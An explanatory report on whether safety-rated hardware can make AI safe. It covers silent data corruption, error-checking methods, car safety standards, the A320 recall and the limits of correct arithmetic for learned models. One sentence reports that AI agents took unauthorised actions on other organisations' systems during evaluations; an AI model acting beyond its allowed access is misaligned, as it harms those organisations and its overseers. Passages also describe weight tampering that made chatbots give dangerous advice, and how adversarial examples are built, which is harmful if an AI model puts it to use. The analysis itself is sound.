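An attacker who can alter a model's weights can choose how it fails. The security company Eclypsium demonstrated this on Nvidia hardware in October 2026, in research that Lyngaas (2026) first reported for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. According to Yam News (2026), Eclypsium's researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. In another test, they raised the probability that a model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The attack took less than a minute,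 and the user would not have noticed it. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks them.

A random bit flip is very unlikely to produce calm, fluent and dangerous advice on one chosen subject. Failure rates such as FIT apply to faults that occur by chance, so they can't be used to estimate the risk from an attacker.

### Different answers to identical prompts

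Developers can make a chatbot always choose the most probable token by setting a number called the temperature to zero. The same prompt should then produce the same answer every time, but it often doesn't.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,230 and 4 first, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem.

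The order changes because a server processes many people's requests together in a batch. To use the whole chip, the software may divide long sums differently for a small batch than for a large one, so a user's result can depend on how many other people are using the service. The difference is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token.

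In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines tested this with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from China. The company sent the model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City.

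The company then rewrote the software so that it adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical on the same hardware, but the software ran more slowly. A test with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement. Thinking Machines says servers with CPUs or TPUs have the same problem. Solving it therefore requires changing the software but not the chip.

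Repeatable answers make hardware faults much easier to find. If a healthy chip always gives the same result, any difference points to a fault, which is how Ma and colleagues detected errors in their servers. On an ordinary chatbot service, an operator who repeats a suspicious request and gets a different answer can't tell whether a bit flipped or the batch size changed. Repeatable answers aren't necessarily safer, though, since a model that misreads an invoice will misread it every time.

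### Serving bugs that resemble hardware faults

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic confirmed the problem on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), which links to a technical postmortem of 17 September. The postmortem attributes the reports to "infrastructure bugs alone" (quoted in Willison, *17th September 2025*, 2025).

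InfoQ (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time. One sent requests to servers set up for a different length of input, and affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another was a wrong setting on TPU servers, which corrupted the output of three models for between four days and just over a week. The third was in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. It caused errors on TPUs in the step that picks the most probable tokens, and affected the Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

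None of the three bugs was a chip defect, and two of them affected TPUs. Anthropic runs Claude on several makes of chip, so the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made them harder to trace. Redesigning hardware for safety has a drawback because every new kind of chip needs its own compiler and settings, and mistakes in those can spoil far more answers than stray particles do.

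### How much of the harm comes from hardware?

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the share of AI harms that hardware faults cause. For accidental faults, a rough calculation suggests that it is below 1%. Take the Llama 3 rate of one silent corruption event in 3.5 million GPU-hours, and suppose that a defective GPU stays in service for a week and spoils every answer. Each event then spoils 168 GPU-hours' worth of answers. If models on sound GPUs give a bad answer 1% of the time, the same 3.5 million GPU-hours also contain 35,000 hours' worth of ordinary bad answers:

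168 / (35,000 + 168) ≈ 0.5%

The week and the 1% are guesses, and the Llama 3 rate comes from training rather than from answering users. If ten times as many defects went unnoticed, the share would be nearly 5%. On the other hand, most defective chips don't spoil every answer, and people are less likely to act on gibberish than on a plausible mistake.

Even this estimate leaves out two possible sources of harm. One is real attacks on GPUs, which victims might never notice. The attacks described above were all demonstrations by researchers, and there are no public figures on real ones. The other is silent corruption in the weights of released models, and nobody knows how much there is. To measure it, a developer would have to repeat the whole training run without faults and compare the two models, which for a leading model would mean paying for the training twice.

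## What can hardware designed for safety guarantee?

Hardware designed for safety can guarantee that a chip runs its program correctly, with a bounded rate of undetected error. Makers of cars and aircraft already rely on this guarantee. It depends on a handful of mechanisms, each of which handles a particular kind of fault and uses memory, chip area, power or time.

### Error-correcting memory

ECC protects numbers while they are in memory. Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published the basic method in 1950. The memory stores check bits alongside the data, and each check bit is set so that a group of positions has an even number of 1s. The groups overlap, so if a bit flips, the combination of groups with an odd number of 1s shows which bit it was.

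Four data bits need three check bits, which go in positions 1, 2 and 4 of a seven-bit word. The data, say 1011, go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. A particle might then flip the bit in position 6.

| Check bit | Positions in its group | Bits as stored | Bits after the flip | Number of 1s after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | even |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | odd |
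| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | odd |

The groups covered by check bits 2 and 4 fail their checks, and 2 + 4 = 6, so the memory flips position 6 back. One more check bit, covering the whole word, lets the memory distinguish two flips from one, although it can't repair two. Server memory typically has 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, or 12.5% more memory. Three flips in one block can defeat the scheme, as the GPUThor attack showed.

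ECC also covers only part of the computer. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, points out that the ECC memory in airliners doesn't protect the processor's registers and cache, which hold the numbers the processor is working on. ECC doesn't catch bad arithmetic either. If a processor multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 43, the memory stores 43 with valid check bits.

### Checking the processor

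Lockstep catches bad arithmetic by running the same instructions on two processor cores while a small circuit compares their outputs at every clock tick. If the outputs differ, the circuit raises an alarm, and the system restarts or goes to its safe state. Designers usually run the second core a couple of ticks behind the first, so that a dip in voltage hits the cores at different points in the program and is unlikely to cause the same mistake in both.

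Lockstep requires a second core, but it catches almost any fault that affects only one core, including kinds of fault that nobody foresaw. Comparing two cores doesn't reveal which one is wrong, so a lockstep pair has to stop when their outputs differ. An aircraft often can't stop, so its designers may use three channels and a voter that follows the majority. Daniels describes this kind of redundancy as the main protection against bit flips in aircraft electronics. Neither lockstep nor voting catches a bug in the program, because every core runs the same program.

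A watchdog timer is a counter with its own clock that restarts the processor when a program hangs. It counts down from, say, 100 milliseconds, and a working program keeps resetting it before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the resets stop and the counter runs out, which triggers the restart. The timer costs almost nothing, but it can't catch a program that produces wrong answers on time, because that program keeps resetting the counter.

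Self-tests find permanent damage. The chip feeds fixed patterns through its own circuits and compares the results with known answers. It can't do its normal work during a full test, so a car typically runs one when the driver switches it on. The test misses soft errors, which leave no lasting damage, and may miss a defect that appears only when the chip is hot. Self-tests also check the other safety mechanisms. Without them, if the comparing circuit in a lockstep pair failed, nobody would notice until one of the cores failed too.

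Radiation hardening reduces the number of faults by using circuits that are harder to upset, duplicating some of them and choosing materials that resist radiation. *When solar radiation grounds our planes*, from Australia's nuclear science organisation ANSTO, reports that the flux of particles from cosmic rays is hundreds of times higher at cruising altitude than at sea level. Airliners still don't use hardened chips because, as Daniels explains, the chips are bigger, heavier and slower and use more power. The hardened processor in NASA's Perseverance rover runs at no more than 200 megahertz, roughly the speed of a desktop computer from the late 1990s. Hardening also doesn't prevent every fault. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) quotes an anecdotal report that a radiation upset caused the rover to lose data and halted its work for several days.

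### A safety-rated AI chip for cars

Many car chips also contain a separate safety processor, a small computer with its own memory, clock and power supply. It collects alarms from the rest of the chip and selects the response. A fault that stops the main processors is therefore less likely to stop the safety processor too.

The TDA4VM, a chip Texas Instruments sells for driver-assistance systems, has two domains, according to its data sheet. The main domain holds the general processors and a matrix-multiplication unit for neural networks, which does up to 8 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The isolated domain holds two small Arm cores that can run in lockstep. Error-correcting codes protect memory in both domains.

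ISO 26262, the international safety standard for car electronics, has four levels, from A to D, the strictest. Texas Instruments aimed for level D throughout its development process to guard against systematic failures. For random hardware failures, it aimed for D in the isolated domain but only B in most of the main domain. The neural network runs on the lower-rated part of the chip, so a car maker that wants level D braking has to add other checks, such as having the lockstep cores test the network's output before the brakes act on it.

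Speed is the main reason for this split. Putting the whole main domain in lockstep would take roughly twice the area and power for the same work. Even without this overhead, the chip is slow by data-centre standards, since an H100 does about 250 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

### Pointers with enforced bounds

CHERI is a processor design that attaches limits to every reference to memory. It protects against bugs and attacks rather than physical faults. An ordinary reference, or pointer, is only a 64-bit address.

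CHERI replaces the pointer with a 128-bit "capability" that holds the address, the limits of the region the program may use, and permissions such as read-only. If a program has a capability for addresses 5,000 to 5,999 and tries to access address 6,000, the processor blocks the access and stops the program.

The protection would be useless if an attacker could write a new capability with wider limits. CHERI prevents this with a one-bit tag for each capability, which the processor stores where ordinary instructions can't reach it. If a program overwrites any part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and no longer accepts the capability as a pointer. A program can narrow the limits of a capability before passing it on, but it can't widen them.

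CHERI makes pointers larger and programs somewhat slower, and developers must recompile old software and sometimes change it. Microsoft's security researchers estimated that CHERI would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety bugs reported to the company in 2019. Most CHERI designs so far are for CPUs and microcontrollers, so they would protect the software around a model more than the model's arithmetic.

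### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Running every calculation twice on an AI chip adds more than 200% overhead, according to *V-ABFT* (2026). But most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, and in 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a way to check that operation with much less overhead. Engineers call it algorithm-based fault tolerance.

Take *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The product is *AB* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], whose columns add up to 62 and 72. The chip can also get these two sums without using *AB*. It adds up the columns of *A*, which gives 4 and 6, and multiplies the result by *B*:

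4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

If a fault turns the 43 into 47, the first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the chip raises an alarm.

Rows work the same way. The rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, so the rows of *AB* must add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. With the fault, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93. The error must therefore be where the second row meets the first column, and the number there must be 4 too large. The chip can change it back to 43 without repeating the multiplication.

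Several errors can cancel out. If the product came out as [[15, 26], [47, 46]], all four numbers would be wrong, but every row and column would still have the right sum. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a randomised test that limits the chance of missing such errors. The chip selects each column of the product independently with probability 1/2, adds up the selected columns row by row, and checks the results against sums calculated from *A* and *B*. In this example, the test catches the error if exactly one of the two columns is selected, which happens half the time. For matrices of any size, a wrong product has at most a 1/2 chance of passing one round and at most a 1/2¹⁰ chance, or about one in a thousand, of passing ten.

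These checks need little arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and columns takes about 2*n*³ operations, and checking the column sums takes about 4*n*²:

4*n*² / 2*n*³ = 2 / *n*

For *n* = 4,096 that is 0.05%, but the measured slowdown is far higher. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reports that an earlier method for GPUs slowed multiplication by 8.89% on average compared with Nvidia's standard software, and *V-ABFT* reports 11.98% on the Ascend 910B, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei. This is partly because the check has to read numbers from memory, and Huang and colleagues note that language models already spend most of their time waiting for memory when they answer users.

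### Rounding and false alarms

The example above uses whole numbers, so the sums match exactly. Language models mostly use numbers with fractions, which computers round, so the two sums differ slightly even on a chip with no faults. Engineers have to choose a threshold and ignore any difference below it.

The choice is hard in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is common in AI. It keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4. Rounding can therefore shift a result near 1,000 by up to 2. If the check uses the rounded results, the shifts in a column of 4,096 of them have this worst case and this typical size:

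worst case = 4,096 × 2 = 8,192

typical size = √4,096 × 4 / √12 ≈ 74

A threshold of 8,192 would never cause a false alarm, but it would let through a result that was wrong by eight times its own size. A threshold of 74, the typical size, would cause a false alarm for about one healthy column in three. Raising it to five times that, or 370, would reduce false alarms to one in about 1.7 million columns, but a busy H100 processes that many in well under a second. The threshold therefore has to be higher than 370, which means a result could be wrong by a third of its size or more without triggering an alarm.

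Ma and colleagues ran into this problem with low-precision numbers when they evaluated checksums for training. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) uses experiments to look for the limit on false alarms, while *V-ABFT* adjusts the threshold to how widely the numbers vary. No threshold can separate a small fault from rounding error, but the worst bit flips multiply a number by a huge factor and are easy to detect.

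Models that use whole numbers avoid the problem, but their checksums can still miss some errors. One published scheme keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 239, which saves space but misses any error that is a multiple of 239. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) uses that scheme on an H100 as the baseline for a method meant to find and correct faults that checksums miss.

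A cheaper check looks only for results that are impossibly large. It relies on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the product of a row of weights *w* and a column of inputs *x*:

|*w* · *x*| ≤ ‖*w*‖ × ‖*x*‖

The second row of *A*, (3, 4), has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the first column of *B*, (5, 7), has length √(25 + 49) ≈ 8.60. Their product can't exceed 43.01. The correct result is 43, so the check would catch a 47 but miss a 40. The limit is this close to the correct result only because the row and column point in nearly the same direction. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, a typical result is nearer 1/64 of the limit, so the check would catch only very large errors. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) tests this approach on language models as a way to reduce overhead. It still favours checksums for the "router", which in some models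 chooses the group of weights that handles each token.

### How much checking a language model needs

Many errors barely change a model's output, so repairing all of them wastes time and energy. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that repairs only the errors likely to matter. It has a grid of 256 by 256 cells, like the first TPU, with extra cells and adders for the checksums. It ignores small errors, counts larger ones, and repeats a multiplication only when there are too many large ones. In simulation, the extra circuits added about 1.4% to the grid's area and 1.8% to its power use.

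The researchers tested the design by lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts. This saves energy, but some circuits then become too slow for the clock and produce wrong bits. They simulated these errors in the attention-key calculations of OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta. The errors raised the model's perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it, and the protected chip used 23% less energy than with earlier methods. The team had set the system to accept a rise of up to 0.3, so the 0.29 partly reflects the limit they chose.

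Other parts of the model tolerated far less, and the energy saving fell to about 3% where the results go straight into normalization, which rescales a list of numbers by their average and spread. One huge error there distorts the scale and changes every number in the list. Settings that work for answering users may also be wrong for training, where Xia and colleagues found that errors in the keys did some of the worst lasting damage.

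Xie and colleagues use the checks to save energy by running their chip at a lower voltage. The chip makes more errors than an ordinary one but repairs enough of them to keep the model's answers nearly as good. A car maker could build in the same circuits and keep the voltage at 0.9 volts, which would reduce errors instead of saving energy.

Huang and colleagues reduce computation differently, by applying checksums only to the layers where faults do the most harm. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to faults, with a fraction of the overhead of checking every layer. They estimated the overhead by counting arithmetic operations, so their estimate excludes the extra memory traffic that they identify as a problem.

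### Hardware targets for cars

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. Its Level D is for functions such as steering, where a failure could easily kill someone and the driver could do little to prevent it.

| Measure | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault coverage | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault coverage | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
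| Rate of dangerous failures | under 100 FIT | under 100 FIT | under 10 FIT |

A single-point fault is dangerous on its own. Suppose the safety-related parts of a chip have a total fault rate of 500 FIT. At level D, the faults that are dangerous on their own and escape the safety mechanisms may make up at most 1% of this:

500 × (1 − 0.99) = 5 FIT

A latent fault, such as a dead comparing circuit in a lockstep pair, goes unnoticed and does no harm until another fault occurs. At most 10% of the remaining 495 FIT, or 49.5 FIT, may be latent. This limit is a strong reason to run self-tests.

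The limit of 10 FIT allows one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. It applies to a whole function, such as steering, including all its sensors and chips, so a single chip is allowed only a share of that failure rate. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day, they drive 365 million hours a year, and a function that just met the limit would fail dangerously about 3.65 times a year across the fleet.

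No manufacturer can confirm such a rate by testing one car, because it would take more than 11,000 years of driving on average to see a single failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate by listing how each component can fail, taking failure rates from handbooks or field data, and estimating how many of the failures each safety mechanism would catch.

### Why 290 FIT and 10 FIT don't compare

Meta's six interruptions from silent data corruption, on 16,000 H100 GPUs in 54 days, came to about 290 FIT. That is 29 times the level D limit of 10 FIT, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Meta counted errors that someone had detected, whereas the limit applies to dangerous failures that the safety mechanisms don't control. A chip with 290 FIT of errors could still meet the limit if it detected all of them in time.

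The rate of undetected errors depends on the share *c* that Meta detected:

undetected rate = 290 × (1 − *c*) / *c*

| Share of errors detected | Undetected errors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.9 FIT |
| 90% | 32 FIT |
| 50% | 290 FIT |
| 10% | 2,610 FIT |

Meta could not measure *c*, because an undetected error leaves no record. The H100's rate could therefore be well under 10 FIT or hundreds of times that figure.

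The figures also differ in what counts as a failure. An error counts towards the car's 10 FIT only if it could lead to a specific hazard, such as the steering turning by itself. Meta counted events that interrupted a training run, and most corruption in training has little effect on the finished model. Finally, Meta observed its failures, while car makers predict theirs and can be wrong if their engineers leave out a type of fault. Data centres found silent data corruption partly because chips were failing in ways factory tests had missed.

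### The conditions on the guarantee

The bound on undetected errors is a product of two numbers:

undetected error rate = fault rate × (1 − coverage)

Both hold only under certain conditions. The fault rate depends on where the chip is and on solar activity. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude briefly rose to almost ten times its normal level. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC), cites an estimate of about 60 radiation-induced errors, or upsets, per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory at the storm's peak. The University of Surrey's *Extreme space weather could disrupt flights and expose passengers to high radiation* (2026) reports that upsets could rise from a few an hour to thousands in an extreme storm. A limit calculated for normal conditions wouldn't hold during such storms.

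The share of faults a protection mechanism catches depends on which faults the engineers considered. Many studies, including *ReaLM*, test their protection with random bit flips. But *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* cites evidence that single-bit flips are a minority of the faults that start in a GPU's logic gates. A mechanism that catches 99% of simulated flips may therefore catch a smaller share of real faults.

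The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the program. If the program specifies the wrong number to multiply by, even a perfect chip will use it. The effect of an undetected hardware error depends on the rest of the program, as Airbus found in 2025.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. The Airbus A320 lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces these preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

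JetBlue's engineers traced the fault to one of the A320's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The ELACs are certified and have backups. They and three other flight computers check one another, so the others can outvote a single faulty one, according to Astronomy. The nose still dropped for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from France's accident investigation agency, cites preliminary information from the US authorities suggesting that this probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

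On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls need. It recalled about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service. Airbus' instructions to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), trace the weakness to one version of the ELAC software, L104, running on one type of ELAC hardware. Earlier versions on the same hardware were unaffected.

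Most aircraft could be fixed by loading the previous software version, L103+, which Airbus estimated would take three hours. Some older computers can't be updated while installed on the aircraft, so mechanics had to replace them with units that already had L103+. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that about 1,000 jets needed new hardware, citing people familiar with the matter. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix.

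In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), space scientists Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer called the solar explanation "somewhat puzzling", because radiation was normal for that altitude on 30 October. SIDC agrees that no solar particle storm was under way and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible cause. It also says Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft computers and ruled out all but a bit flip from radiation.

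The newsletter Visual Approach (2025) is more sceptical. It found the same quiet data for 30 October, and it reports no known aircraft problems during the much stronger storm in November, when the recall hadn't yet begun and L104 was still in use. The lack of known problems in November is only weak evidence against a bit flip, because a particle would have to hit specific bits, perhaps at a specific moment such as a switchover, and that might easily not happen in one storm.

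Investigators had not determined the cause as of their latest published documents. In its preliminary report of January 2026, the NTSB named a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor and left the investigation open. In July 2026, EASA, the European regulator, replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026). EASA kept the ban on L104 and again described a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor", without mentioning radiation.

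Daniels, who wrote software for the landing gear of the Airbus A380, suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels didn't check and that the software didn't protect well enough. On the A380, he and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical number, one of them with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the mismatch and restore the number from another. He makes clear that his explanation for the A320 is a guess, but it would account for the success of the older software. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104 as protection against loss of control in flight.

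A computer's software doesn't affect how often particles strike it, so if Airbus is right about the bit flip, the update changed the effect of a flip, and a systematic failure in the software made a random hardware failure dangerous. Hardened chips would have made the flip less likely, but they would have taken years to design and certify, while most airlines could load the old software overnight.

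## Why does correct hardware not make a learned model safe?

A chip can apply a learned model's weights exactly and still produce a dangerous answer, because the mistake may be in the weights. A learned model also usually has no specification of what it should compute. The A320's flight computers had one, so everyone could agree that the sudden nose-down movement was wrong.

### Accurate calculation and acceptable output

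The weights of a finished model define a function *f*. For an input *x*, such as a camera image, *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers that exact arithmetic would give. For a chatbot, these are the probabilities of the next token, before the software picks one. Real chips round their results and occasionally go wrong, so let *c*(*x*) be the numbers the chip actually computes. A hardware guarantee limits the difference between the two:

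|*c*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *ε*

This holds for each number in the output, apart from a small rate of undetected faults. Safety requires something else:

*c*(*x*) ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *A*(*x*) is the set of acceptable outputs for that input, and ∈ means "belongs to". *A*(*x*) doesn't appear in the hardware guarantee. If a hospital changed its dosage rules, *A*(*x*) would change for a model that recommends doses, but the weights, the chip and *ε* would stay the same. A chip designer can prove the guarantee without knowing what the model is for, but can't prove from the guarantee alone that the model is safe.

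The guarantee still has some value. If *f*(*x*) is inside the acceptable set by more than *ε*, an accurate chip keeps the output acceptable. Developers can also test a model on one chip and expect nearly the same results on another. But if *f*(*x*) is outside the set by more than *ε*, an accurate chip will always produce an unacceptable output.

### A defaced stop sign

Suppose a car's sign classifier gives each possible sign a score and chooses the highest. For a defaced stop sign, its weights give 3.1 to "speed limit" and 1.2 to "stop". On a chip accurate to 0.001, the scores can come no closer than this:

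lowest score for "speed limit" = 3.1 − 0.001 = 3.099

highest score for "stop" = 1.2 + 0.001 = 1.201

The model gives "speed limit" the highest score every time the car sees that image. Only errors adding up to 1.9 could reverse the order of the scores, and that is 950 times what the chip allows. A second chip running in lockstep would compute the same scores, so the circuit that compares them would raise no alarm. Voting among several copies of the model fails for the same reason.

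The classifier would also seem fairly sure of itself. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With only these two signs to choose from, the probability of "speed limit" is:

e³·¹ / (e³·¹ + e¹·²) ≈ 0.87

The benefit of a better chip depends on how often each kind of error occurs. If the car misreads one sign in 1,000 because of its weights and one in a billion because of undetected chip faults, the total is:

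0.001 + 0.000000001 = 0.001000001

A perfect chip would remove about a millionth of the errors. This figure is based on invented error rates for the model and the chip, but the chip's share of the errors stays small as long as the model makes far more mistakes than the chip.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the model's own error rate as a sum over all possible inputs:

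error rate = Σ *p*(*x*) × *wrong*(*x*)

In this formula, *p*(*x*) is the probability of meeting input *x* in use, and *wrong*(*x*) is 1 if the network's answer differs from the true one and 0 if it doesn't. The resulting error rate corresponds to the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. If the network misreads every defaced sign and no others, and one sign in 1,000 is defaced, the error rate is 0.001. In a town where ten times as many signs are defaced, it rises to 0.01 with the same weights and chip.

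A learned model's error rate can be divided by cause. Suppose a network is wrong 5% of the time, the same layout with the best possible weights would be wrong 3% of the time, and the best possible classifier of any kind would be wrong 1% of the time. Imperfect training then accounts for two percentage points and the layout for another two. The last point comes from ambiguous cases, such as images that different people label differently. More accurate arithmetic would not reduce any of these three sources of error.

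Bensalem and colleagues argue that engineers can make hardware and ordinary software extremely reliable because they have specifications to work from, but that learned models are unlikely to be as reliable. The car safety standard ISO 21448 already covers hazards that arise even when every component is working, because the system's abilities are too limited or its specification is incomplete.

High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, a principle that Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. A railway track circuit that often fails by turning the signal red is unreliable but safe. In 2016, a reliable system proved unsafe when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Dobbe recounts that US investigators found Autopilot was not designed to identify a lorry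 crossing its path, and could not do so. They also criticised a design that let drivers stop paying attention. A more accurate processor would not have corrected either problem.

### Inputs that fool more than one model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. A simple classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose the lead of "speed limit" over "stop" is a weighted sum of the image's pixels, with weights *v*. An attacker who changes every pixel by a small amount *δ*, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases that lead by:

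*δ* × (|*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|)

With 10,000 pixels, an average weight of 0.05 (ignoring signs) and a change of 1% of the brightness range, the increase is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05 = 5. If "stop" was ahead by 3.1 on the clean image, "speed limit" is now ahead by 1.9, yet a person would hardly see the difference. Doing the calculation by hand would give the same wrong answer, so the error is not in the chip. Real networks are more complicated, but attackers can use their slopes to choose pixel changes in much the same way.

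These inputs often fool models other than the one used to make them. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces the finding to Szegedy and colleagues in 2014, who saw it in networks with different layouts and different training data. An attacker can therefore prepare an input on a substitute model and try it on a model they have never seen. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies this threat to detectors of AI-generated images.

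Developers often train models on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool, but the resulting models can help attackers fool other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on these models transfer better to other models than examples made on ordinary ones. The effect appeared both within and between two very different families of image network.

However, adversarial examples are far from certain to transfer between models. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will fool an unseen model. They think the practical threat is often overstated.

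These studies compare models rather than chips, so they can't alone show that hardware is irrelevant. The arithmetic is stronger evidence, because an adversarial example that changes the scores by far more than *ε* will work on any accurate chip that runs the same weights. Given the transfer results, it may still work even on a model with new weights.

### Failures in 2026 without a reported hardware fault

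In June 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the automated driving systems of 3,871 cars because the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

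The filing mentions no hardware fault, although its field for the cause is blank. Waymo's remedy was new software and changes to its operations, and NHTSA lists the defect under self-driving software. Seven cars also made the same mistake on the same day, which looks much more like a systematic failure than seven independent chip faults.

Even after the update, California's motor vehicle department restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November over repeated incursions into construction zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Another 2026 recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, concerns flooded roads. The cars' sensors detected possible flooding, but the system wrongly slowed the cars instead of stopping them.

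AI agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, have had comparable failures. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' computer systems during evaluations. Neither company reported a hardware fault, and a random fault is very unlikely to produce a long series of coherent steps.

### Why a chip can't recognise a harmful output

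ECC, lockstep and checksums all compare a result with a reference, such as a second core's output. To check for harm, the chip would need *A*(*x*) as its reference, but nobody has specified *A*(*x*) for most tasks people give AI.

Often the chip doesn't have the information needed to tell whether an output is safe. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends 500 milligrams of paracetamol, which is a normal dose for an adult but a dangerous one for a newborn. If the user hasn't mentioned the patient's age, the chip processes the same numbers in both cases. Any test that uses only those numbers must give the same result for both patients, so it will be wrong about one of them. A more sophisticated circuit can't solve this, because the computer never received the patient's age.

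*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance. The motor commands could be identical in both places. The report adds that properties involving meaning usually can't be written as a formula for a verification tool to check. Monitors that watch a system in operation have a related problem, since they don't have the true answer either.

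A developer can instead use a second model to check the first one's output and block anything dangerous. This can work well, but the safety judgement then depends on the second model, and the chip only runs that model. The second model is also a learned function, with its own *f* and its own mistakes.

Some safety rules can be written as numerical comparisons. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a car that never drives above the speed limit. A very simple circuit could enforce this rule by comparing the car's speed with the limit. But if the limit comes from the sign classifier, and the classifier misreads a defaced sign, the circuit will enforce the wrong limit.

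### Could different chips favour models that are easier to check?

Hardware doesn't change what a given set of weights computes, but it may influence which kinds of model people build. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary methods decades before the networks became successful, but CPUs were badly suited to the arithmetic. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

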